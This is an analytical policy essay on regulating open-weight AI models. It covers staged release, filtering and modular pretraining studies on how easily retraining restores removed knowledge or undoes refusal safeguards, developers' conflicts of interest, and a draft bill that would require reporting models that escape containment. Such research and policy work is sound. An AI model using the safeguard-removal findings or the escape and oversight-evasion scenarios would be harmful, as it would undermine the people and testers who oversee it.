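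A developer can also release a model in stages, first as a service and later as weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. While a model is available only as a service, testers can look for problems that the developer can still fix, and owners of vulnerable software have time to repair it.

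The delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has to be long enough for independent testers to use. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which left about eight working days, short of the twenty that AEF-1 gives as a common minimum. A regulator could require the longer period and make the release of the weights depend on the test results, so that testing could change the decision rather than only delay it.

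The last of these choices is who answers for a modified version. It seems sensible to divide responsibility according to how much the modification costs. The original developer would answer for cheap, predictable changes, such as removing refusals, and would test for them before release. A company that does major retraining would have to test its own version before publishing it. Holding the original developer responsible for everything would be unfair, because it can't foresee every use or afford to insure against it, and holding only the modifier responsible would be useless when the modifier is anonymous.

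Companies that run open models for paying customers are easier to find than anonymous people who modify them. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires some of these companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but not companies that use the model only internally. A law could similarly require companies that host open models to add safeguards. Criminals who run the model themselves would ignore both the licence and the law. Courts also haven't settled whether a developer is negligent if its open model later enables a large attack, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya knows of no precedent.

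### Making open weights safer

If a model never learns something dangerous, users have less to uncover by removing its safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. Researchers from EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computing, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

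The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. Even retraining on harmless encyclopedia text soon undid one such safeguard, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

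This improvement is impressive but has clear limits. A filtered model could still answer the questions when someone gave it a passage containing the answer. None of the defences the researchers tried worked against that method combined with retraining. The models were small, and the researchers measured danger only indirectly, with a multiple-choice test of related but fairly harmless facts. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that running a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker very little. Good training material might be a bigger obstacle, since the texts and questions the researchers used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

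Removing only some of the material may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained on the full amount.

Moonshot tried removal on a much larger model, K3.1 Pro, taking security-related material out of two stages of its training but keeping the general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could turn recently disclosed software flaws into working attacks. Maier reports that the released model succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material.

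Moonshot's removal of training material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) puts the previous model's score at 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the increase since that model. It may hinder an attacker even less if they can try more than three times. The score also applies to the model as released. A rule-maker would want to know how much of the missing skill returns when someone retrains the model on the kind of material Moonshot took out.

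Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, and other developers could do the same. But a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous, particularly if the frontier is moving quickly.

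Modular training would let a developer keep a model's knowledge of a sensitive subject and remove it only from the public version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The method adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject and mostly confines what the model learns about virology, for example, to the virology group. Deleting that group removes most of the knowledge. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 possible versions. A developer could publish the weights without the virology group and let a vetted laboratory use the full model.

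In the researchers' experiments, deleting a group worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and it resisted hostile retraining about as well as filtering did. Deletion worked better than filtering when half the training data had no topic labels, which is more realistic. However, the largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion class, about 600 times as large. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could complete dangerous tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model.

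Removal had a larger effect on larger models when Roland and colleagues compared each with an unrestricted model of the same size, but larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to have lost. If the legal limit is a fixed level of ability, a future model could exceed it even with the virology group deleted.

These methods probably suit some entries on the list better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general inclinations such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. Biological weapons knowledge may be of the first kind. Hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, which could be why Moonshot's removal accomplished less, although the models and tests are too different to be sure. Deception isn't a body of facts, so filtering may not work for it.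 Requiring tests after a model has been modified would reward developers whose removal lasts, whatever method they used, while restricting open models regardless of the results would give developers no reason to try.

### Benefits that a test of danger leaves out

A test of hacking ability doesn't measure the benefits of an open-weight model, the clearest of which is its use in research. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how missing training data changes a model's behaviour, which outsiders can't do without access to the weights.

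Other users need privacy or permanence. Mishcon de Reya uses open models for material that can't leave its own computers, such as legally privileged documents. It also uses them for work that a court or regulator may later want to retrace, because a closed developer can change or retire its model at any time. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues more broadly that open weights are the only way a user can really own an AI.

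Open models also add competition. OpenAI and Google offer open-weight models but reserve their most capable systems for services they control, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Customers who want to run a strong model themselves have to get one from other developers, and a rule that blocked those models would leave customers more dependent on a few companies.

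The arguments about whether open models help defenders are more evenly balanced. According to Mishcon de Reya, Hugging Face's defenders had commercial models that were restricted in the skills they needed, while OpenAI had relaxed the restrictions on the attacking models. The firm also says that commercial models often refuse security testing that a client has authorised in writing, and that running open models locally is the only reliable way to do it. But Anthropic doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine could take years. The benefit to defenders should therefore count for more when testers are checking for hacking risks than when they are checking for pandemic risks.

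Astral Codex Ten would wait before restricting open weights, because the first AI-assisted attacks would probably be small and governments would then react. This is a reasonable bet for hacking, since companies can repair their software after an attack. It is a worse bet for biology, because a ban after the first attack would not delete the copies people had already downloaded, and the essay concedes that AI might improve too fast for a small attack to come first. There may not be much time in any case. The Decoder reports that the UK institute estimated open models trail the leading models by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

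Testers shouldn't weigh these benefits. Being good at measuring a model's hacking ability gives them no special knowledge of what a hospital gains by keeping patient records on its own machines, and no authority to trade that gain against the risk of an attack. METR was right to say that it had not judged the merits of releasing gpt-oss. Developers shouldn't decide alone either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* argues that a developer's own judgement is not enough for releasing a genuinely dangerous model, open or closed, and says developers should set out their evidence, assumptions and remaining doubts for independent review.

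A legislature could name the benefits that count and have an agency weigh them whenever a model comes close to the limit. The agency should measure benefits as it measures danger, by comparing the model with what people already have. A law firm that already runs a good open model, for example, gains only the new model's improvement over it. The agency should also publish its estimate of the benefits that would be lost if it refused a model, because officials will be blamed for an attack that uses a model they approved, but rarely for a hospital tool that was never built because they refused one.

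## Limiting the role of developers with a stake in open-weight rules

An agency that weighs the dangers of an open-weight model against its benefits will get much of its information from companies with a financial stake in the decision. If customers can download a model that does the same work as a closed one, they pay only for computing, so developers who sell access to closed models must cut their prices or lose customers. A rule that delays or blocks the open model protects those developers from this competition, even if the people who proposed the rule only wanted to prevent pandemics.

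The same developer has evidence that rule-makers need. Its models usually acquire a dangerous skill some months before open models do, so its staff can describe the skill while there is still time to prepare. It also sees how people try to misuse its service and how often its safeguards stop them. A government would write worse rules if it ignored this evidence, but accepting the developer's claims unchecked might lead to rules that protect it from open-weight competitors.

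### What a conflict of interest can show

People who accuse a closed developer of self-interest may mean that it doesn't believe its own warnings, that its evidence is slanted, or that its proposal is bad policy. Any one of these can be true without the others. Sincere staff can produce slanted evidence because they look hardest for the dangers they already fear. A company can also propose a good rule without believing its own warnings, just as a seat-belt manufacturer that cares only about sales can lobby for a law that saves lives.

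The accusations also call for different evidence. The best test of a company's sincerity is whether it acts on its stated beliefs when doing so costs it money. Outsiders can detect slanted evidence by repeating the tests or seeing the results the company left out. Judging a proposal requires working out what it would prevent and what drawbacks it would have, and the proposer's motives affect neither.

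A conflict of interest doesn't prove any of the three accusations, but it is a good reason to check them. For example, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical research, found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were about 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked. This doesn't show that any particular sponsored study is wrong, but regulators should look at the data behind such studies.

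In an example with invented numbers, one in five open models is dangerous, and a neutral tester and a rival developer each flag 95% of the dangerous ones. The neutral tester also wrongly flags 10% of the safe models, and the rival wrongly flags 60%. A model flagged by the neutral tester then has about a 70% chance of being dangerous, while one flagged by the rival has only about a 28% chance. That is still higher than the original 20%, so the rival's warning could justify testing the model, though hardly banning it.

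### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, described it as among the most capable models anywhere and reported that Washington was soon debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training K3 on Fable 5's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

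Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. It also noted that closed developers stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces an open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published on 24 July. They argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but wrote that closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

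OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined.

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, and acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition. He asked instead for stricter controls on chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agreed with much of the letter but did not accept its claims that openness necessarily helps people develop safeguards or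 favours defenders, and he wanted tests to settle such questions.

The signatories also favoured rigorous evaluation, so the two sides were closer than the row suggested. They disagreed about timing. Amodei wanted tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, while the signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for phishing, but for an engineered pandemic it would mean adding protections only after the disaster had happened.

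### The charge of capture, and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote, in effect, that Anthropic would not stop until it had "kneecapped" open source. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* quotes his posts and one by the investor Bill Gurley, who attributed Anthropic's reluctance to do so to its commercial strategy. In August, Sacks again accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of seeking regulatory capture (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He predicted that a regulatory agency would make models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

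The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* also found a desire for control behind the talk of safety. It reported that Anthropic had covertly throttled some AI researchers' work with Fable 5, and that when they found out, the company only made the throttling visible. Security researchers then had to use open models instead, which would matter even if Anthropic's motives were pure.

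Techdirt made the most precise objection, that if tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper competitors. This is right about the misuse of released models, but Amodei's case for the crackdown rests mainly on the fear that China could nearly match American models with far fewer chips. American testers would never see a model that a developer gave only to the Chinese army. Still, of Amodei's three measures, the crackdown most directly benefits Anthropic commercially.

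The accusation against Moonshot also depends on evidence the public can't check. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, switched it off on 12 June after the government's order, and restored it on 1 July. Customers had less than three weeks with it before K3 came out, and people who spoke to Techdirt didn't see how Moonshot could have copied it in that time. Their doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out some late training on Fable's answers. Anthropic's account records and Moonshot's training records would be much better evidence, and an agency could inspect them confidentially before anyone imposed sanctions.

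In a post that Kahn describes, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors over frontier companies. He pointed to exemptions for firms with low revenue or small training budgets and for less capable models. Those exemptions are real, but they do not help the large rivals that worry Anthropic's investors, such as Meta.

Anthropic's proposed threshold for outside evaluation is also lower than the FRONTIER Act's. Under its June framework, developers of large models would need outside evaluation once their annual AI revenue passed $500 million or their research spending passed $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act requires continuing assessment by licensed testers only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become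 a Privilege for Incumbents*. Smaller "large developers" would instead have annual audits of whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic's lower threshold would cover more of its competitors, but also more models that could be dangerous, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic chose the threshold to burden competitors.

Techdirt warns that compulsory tests can protect large firms from competition because small ones can't afford them. The fee alone would offer little protection. Two fairly thorough audits a year would cost about $2 million in total. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million floor and about 0.003% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to a Bloomberg figure that Kahn cites. The smaller company's share is 130 times larger but still small. An open-weight developer has more to fear from failing a test than from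 the fee when it can't add safeguards to the weights it has released, so anyone checking for regulatory capture should examine the pass mark and the penalties before the price.

Kahn defends regulation in general using the example of restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. A rule can therefore be worth having even if it helps big companies somewhat. The comparison is less reassuring for frontier AI, where losing one or two competitors would change the whole market.

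The evidence of Anthropic's sincerity is mixed. When the government restricted its models in June, Anthropic objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. The Next Web pointed out that this closely resembled the case for open weights. Selling access to a model is different from publishing it permanently, but if Anthropic wants regulators to consider what people can already get elsewhere, it should accept the same argument from Moonshot.

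Sacks proposed his own test in September. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if their unreleased models were so frightening. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know this was another attempt at capture. In November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A delay like that loses a developer ground in a race, so it counts somewhat in Anthropic's favor under Sacks's test, but it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic is right about open weights.

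### What the signatories stand to gain

The companies that signed the letter also have a stake in the rules. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* notes that Nvidia sells chips to everyone and that Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models, so all of them gain if open models spread. Nvidia had earlier warned investors that restrictions on Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen could hurt its business, according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*. Nvidia's chips are in much of America's AI infrastructure, and Capacity reported that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said America wins when the Chinese models run best on American infrastructure.

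Other signatories, such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and CoreWeave, rent computing power to people who run open models. Amazon and Microsoft do the same on a larger scale. The letter also asks the government to expand start-ups' access to computing power and to invest in shared training resources. Some of that money would presumably go to the signatories.

None of this makes the letter wrong. Open models probably do strengthen competition, whether or not Nvidia profits from them. But the signatories also wrote that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, supporting this mainly by comparing models with open-source software. Someone who finds a flaw in shared software can usually publish a fix, but no published fix can stop an already downloaded model from explaining how to culture a virus. The signatories should have to show that openness makes AI safer, just as Anthropic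 should have to show that it doesn't.

OpenAI's and Google's signatures are weak testimony against their own interests, even though both companies mainly sell access to closed models. Both also publish open-weight models, signing committed them to nothing, and by the time they signed, their absence had become an embarrassing news story.

### From a disclaimer to a draft bill

Anthropic said in March 2024 that it lacked the legitimacy to decide what open models may do, but by July it was seeking changes to SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic proposed that the state hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, said that his amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed Wiener's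 later bill, SB 53, while saying that the federal government was the best place to address frontier AI safety.

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic named four risks that it said governments should make developers test for, whether or not they publish their weights. It had once wanted trusted third parties to define almost this same "narrow and serious" list. Anthropic acknowledged that policymakers might need to adjust the risks and that readers would disagree with some of its proposals.

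On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarise its main terms. For the FRONTIER Act, the table also draws on amuseonx and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

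| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | A "significant" risk of catastrophe, or failures such as an inadequate outside evaluation | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who can stop it | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The commerce secretary, subject to later review |
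| Evaluators | Explore licensing and pooled or public funding | They register with Commerce; developers may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Commerce licenses them for the largest developers |
| State laws | Override them narrowly, and only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Override those on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Override some, with exceptions |

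Anthropic's draft takes its harm floor from California's SB 53, where it helps define the dangers that developers must assess and disclose. The draft also uses the floor to limit when the government may stop a model. A high floor is much easier to defend for assessment and disclosure rules than for an emergency power. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the floor, and that AI-powered fraud would not count at all.

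The word "imminent" may matter more than the number. In June, Anthropic mentioned imminent risk only as a reason to allow faster or temporary remedies. In the October draft, imminence became a condition for blocking a model at all. That condition suits a model that is already attacking a power grid, but it suits biological weapons badly, because a criminal might need months of laboratory work after getting help from a model, and a judge could reasonably find that no attack was imminent. With an open-weight model, the government would then have missed its only good chance to act, which is before publication.

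Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, also objected that the draft told the judge to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, but not the harm to the public from leaving the model alone. He thought the bill would leave people less protected from catastrophes than existing law does. The blogger thezvi collected his comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but he considered it weaker on emergency powers and objected that it did not license auditors.

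The part about state laws is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier statements. In June it wrote that Congress should not override state law without a regime that "meets or exceeds" the strongest measures in its framework. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) reported that Wiener questioned whether the draft met that standard. The draft's grounds for stopping a model plainly did not meet it. The draft would also have replaced much of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

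These terms do not fit the usual account of regulatory capture very well, because a closed developer that wanted to crush open rivals would make it easy for the government to block models, and this draft made it difficult. They fit better with a developer's interest in limiting the government's power over its own models. In June, the government had forced Anthropic to take its best models offline. The draft would have barred every department except Commerce from suspending a model, and required Commerce to persuade a judge. The journalist Kelsey Piper, also quoted by thezvi, concluded that Anthropic was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at will. Bullock thought there could be a respectable reason for such limits, since a president might abuse emergency powers against a company he disliked. The same limits can also protect Anthropic from a justified order.

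Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded on 18 October, and thezvi quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to rewrite the language on state laws to keep a role for states in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down its models. He said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", and that the bar for blocking a model should not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He also defended some of the draft's provisions, which let a court halt a model's internal use and required developers to report a model that escaped containment and reached outside systems.

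The Russian report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) says Sacks attacked the draft from the other side, arguing that its lower threshold for frontier systems could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. Anthropic had not produced a final version by then. Six weeks after Cimino's reply, Amodei outlined stronger legislation, including a government power to block models found unsafe in independent testing.

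### Proposing a law and deciding one

Anthropic can answer that it decided nothing, since it sent a proposal to elected legislators who could ignore it. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see how the June framework would look as a bill, and that the draft was meant to get early feedback. On this view the 2024 disclaimer still stands, because a company can legitimately suggest a rule that it lacks the authority to make.

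Companies, charities and private citizens all send draft laws to legislators. Banning this would deprive legislators of useful work and, in the United States, conflict with the constitutional right to petition the government. But leaving the decision to legislators protects the public only if they have other proposals, enough expertise to compare them, and the freedom to say no.

Congress did have the FRONTIER Act for comparison, but Congress's expertise is less certain. A legislator with two staff members on AI will find it easier to amend a finished bill than to define "imminent" from scratch. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, Mother Jones reported. Meta, which signed the open-weights letter, also put $65 million into politics and then withdrew $25 million of it, according to a post that thezvi quotes.

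There is some evidence that Anthropic can delay legislation as well as make suggestions. Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bipartisan bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the senators may have had good reasons to listen to the company. But if the report is right, Anthropic has too much influence to fairly describe itself as one voice among many.

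Secrecy weakens the defence further. Other developers, open-model users and state officials could not comment on a draft they had never seen, and Anthropic would not say how widely it had circulated it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Public criticism improved the proposal, but only after the draft leaked. Critics found the weakest clauses within a day or two of Politico publishing it, and Anthropic promised changes two days after publication.

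### Using interested experts without giving them control

Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer than AI has. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes scientists to judge whether substances cause cancer. IARC can admit someone with essential knowledge and a conflicting interest as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists can share what they know, but they may not draft the sections that describe or interpret the cancer data, or take part in the final judgement. The role also applies to people with interests outside industry. In IARC's 2015 review of the weedkiller glyphosate, a scientist who drew a part-time salary from an environmental group served as an invited specialist.

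Rule-makers could give Anthropic and Nvidia much the same role in decisions about open-weight models. Both could explain what they know to the panel or agency in charge, but neither could vote, set the pass mark or draft the rules. The ban on drafting matters because whoever writes the first version of a rule can settle much of it before anyone votes. Advocacy groups that had staked their reputations on an answer would face the same limits.

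Before taking part, each company should disclose how it would gain or lose from open-weight rules. "We develop AI" is too vague. Anthropic should state how much of its revenue comes from selling closed access and which competitors it has accused of distillation, and Nvidia should estimate how much it earns from customers who run open models. Disclosure is not enough by itself. In experiments that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, advisers who had to reveal a conflict gave more biased advice than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

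Companies should therefore also supply evidence that others can check. This is unusually easy for claims about open models, because an independent tester can download the same weights and repeat the test. If Anthropic says that K3 helps people make pathogens, for example, others can check that themselves. EleutherAI, which signed the letter and has an obvious interest in openness, had set a good example by publishing the models behind its research on filtering so that sceptics could try to break them.

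Evidence from account records or about dangerous biology can't be fully public, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a better model here than IARC, which relies on published research. Drug companies give the FDA detailed trial data in confidence, and its staff reanalyse it. An AI agency could examine distillation records or misuse reports in the same way and publish its conclusions without revealing confidential details. It would need staff who could do the analysis; otherwise it would have to rely on the developer's summary.

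Comments and draft laws can nearly always be public. A legislature can't stop a company from sending it a draft bill, but it can require its members and staff to post any draft they receive from a company the bill would regulate, along with the sender's name. Agencies could likewise disclose meetings and written submissions. This would prevent some frank conversations, and companies might move others to private dinners, but competitors could still challenge a company's proposed definition before it became law.

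Someone without a stake in the rules should estimate the cost of testing. Anthropic has a reason to call it cheap, and the companies that sell or host open models have a reason to call it ruinous. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would be suitable. The FRONTIER Act would already have it examine the market for testers every year for capacity, independence and barriers to entry. Congress could also ask it to collect testers' actual bills and developers' release dates, and to report separately on open and closed models. Besides fees, the office should count the losses from wrongly failing a safe model, which will usually be higher for an open developer.

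## Revising the list and agreeing on it between countries

Better figures on the cost of testing will change little unless somebody can amend the list in response. If a legislature took two years to add a danger, each leading developer would release about a dozen models in that time, at a rate of one every two months. Adding dangers too hastily also causes problems. As Anthropic noted in 2024, rules are hard to remove once passed, and a test that no longer produces useful information can go on delaying releases for years.

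As Singer and colleagues describe it, California lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and has public bodies check the disclosures. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better laws. This approach only works if the evidence can lead to changes in the list.

### Review clauses that leave the dangers alone

Most frontier AI laws and proposals are meant to be updated as the technology changes, but in the American examples the updates mainly concern which companies must comply. Under Anthropic's June framework, an agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with input from industry, academia, government and civil society. Anthropic expects that the list of four risks may need adjusting too, but doesn't say who would adjust it.

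The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Congress, lets the energy secretary propose a new definition of the AI systems it covers. The definition takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. A joint resolution needs the same votes and signature as a bill, so the secretary can do little more than suggest a change. The bill has no procedure for amending its list of "adverse AI incidents", but the wording is so broad that officials might often be able to extend the list by interpretation, without a vote. For example, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which could describe a customer service chatbot that gives legal advice.

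California's SB 53 is more precise, which makes it harder to interpret broadly. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to three definitions every year from 2027. These definitions concern which models and developers the law covers. The requirement does not extend to the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the list. The department must consider scientific literature, accepted standards and comments from outsiders, including the open-source community, but the legislature does not have to follow its advice. An earlier draft let the attorney general issue regulations to change who was covered. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

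Also from 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature an annual summary of serious incidents. Legislators would learn a good deal from it about dangers already on the list, but it would offer very little evidence for adding new ones, because the law mostly defines an incident by reference to the listed dangers. For example, a chatbot that encouraged suicides would probably not fit any of the four kinds of incident that developers must report.

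The EU's Code of Practice is easier to change. Its chairs recommended allowing emergency updates with immediate effect in very rare cases, and wanted the AI Office to issue guidance continually. The Office has begun issuing such guidance. In July 2026 it told the companies that signed the Code that data on how people use a model after release can be used to assess systemic risks, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). It also said that only in exceptional circumstances could companies rely on arguments about "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what already exists.

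Usage data could well reveal a harm that nobody had listed. But the AI Office gave this guidance in a meeting with the signatory companies and published its account more than two weeks later. Other people should be able to comment before guidance changes what testers look for. The EU has one outside source of warnings, a panel of 60 independent experts. Under the AI Act, the panel can alert the Office to a model it suspects of posing a risk across the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the panel has held its first meeting.

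| Rules | Who can add a danger | Who can remove one | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress, by a new law | Congress; the whole programme also ends after seven years unless renewed | None, though Congress gets a yearly plan based on test results |
| EU Code | The AI Office, by having the Code revised; developers must also identify other risks from their own models | The AI Office, by having the Code revised | A link to the most advanced capabilities, among other considerations |
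| California's SB 53 | The legislature, by a new law | The legislature, by a new law | None; the yearly advice covers other definitions |

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, while Congress can take years to pass a change even when most people agree on it. The group therefore wants a federal agency to have the power to adjust which developers are covered, what their safety frameworks contain and which incidents they report. The proposal doesn't cover the list of dangers, so changing that would still require either a new law or a temporary power to add entries.

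The EU has also added a harm through ordinary legislation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that a 2026 law banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The same law delayed the rules for high-risk systems, including those used in employment, until December 2027. The law imposed a ban rather than a test, but it shows that legislators can act fairly quickly on one everyday harm while postponing action on another.

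### Taking a danger off

None of the four sets of rules specifies what evidence would justify removing a danger from the list. The seven-year limit in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would end useful and useless tests alike. It would be better to review each entry separately, and to distinguish between retiring a test and removing a danger. The Astra models' perfect record on Zero Energy, for example, is a reason to build a harder test or examine safeguards more closely, but not to stop testing for cyberattacks.

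The agency could reasonably remove the danger itself from the list if another regulator had taken over responsibility for it, or if repeated studies had shown that models add nothing to what criminals can already do. Developers will often claim that models add nothing, so the agency should have to publish the studies and invite objections before it agrees.

Developers can weaken their own commitments much faster than the public can add to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that under SB 53, a company can drop a commitment just by publishing an updated policy. The company must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. Adding a new danger to the list requires a majority in both houses and the governor's signature.

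### Adding automated AI research

Automated AI research and development means using AI systems to build better ones. If AI did all of this work, each generation of models could produce the next with little human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argues that the public is relying mainly on faith in the leading developers for this to go well, and that there are no specific legal limits on what they do with the resulting systems. Singer and colleagues say that California still needs to respond to this prospect.

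SB 53 already covers a small part of the problem by requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. But legislators could not simply add "automated research" to the law's three kinds of catastrophe, because faster research does not by itself cause 50 deaths. Anthropic's framework deals with this by listing automated research in fields where it could accelerate or amplify the other three risks.

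It would therefore work better as a trigger for other duties than as another type of disaster. Suppose testers must examine a developer's models every 120 days, as the proposed Massachusetts amendment would require. If AI doubles the pace of the developer's progress, the models will change as much in 60 days as they used to in 120, so testers would need to examine them twice as often to keep up. The entry could require outside testers to estimate the acceleration, and could shorten the interval between examinations whenever their estimate passed a set level.

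The existing rules would handle this proposal in different ways:

- Under Anthropic's framework, automated research is already on the list. If it weren't, the annual review of covered developers would give nobody a clear way to add it.
- The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't list it as an adverse incident, but the secretary's plan for Congress must report what testing shows about "automated AI development capabilities". Congress would get the evidence every year and would still have to pass a law.
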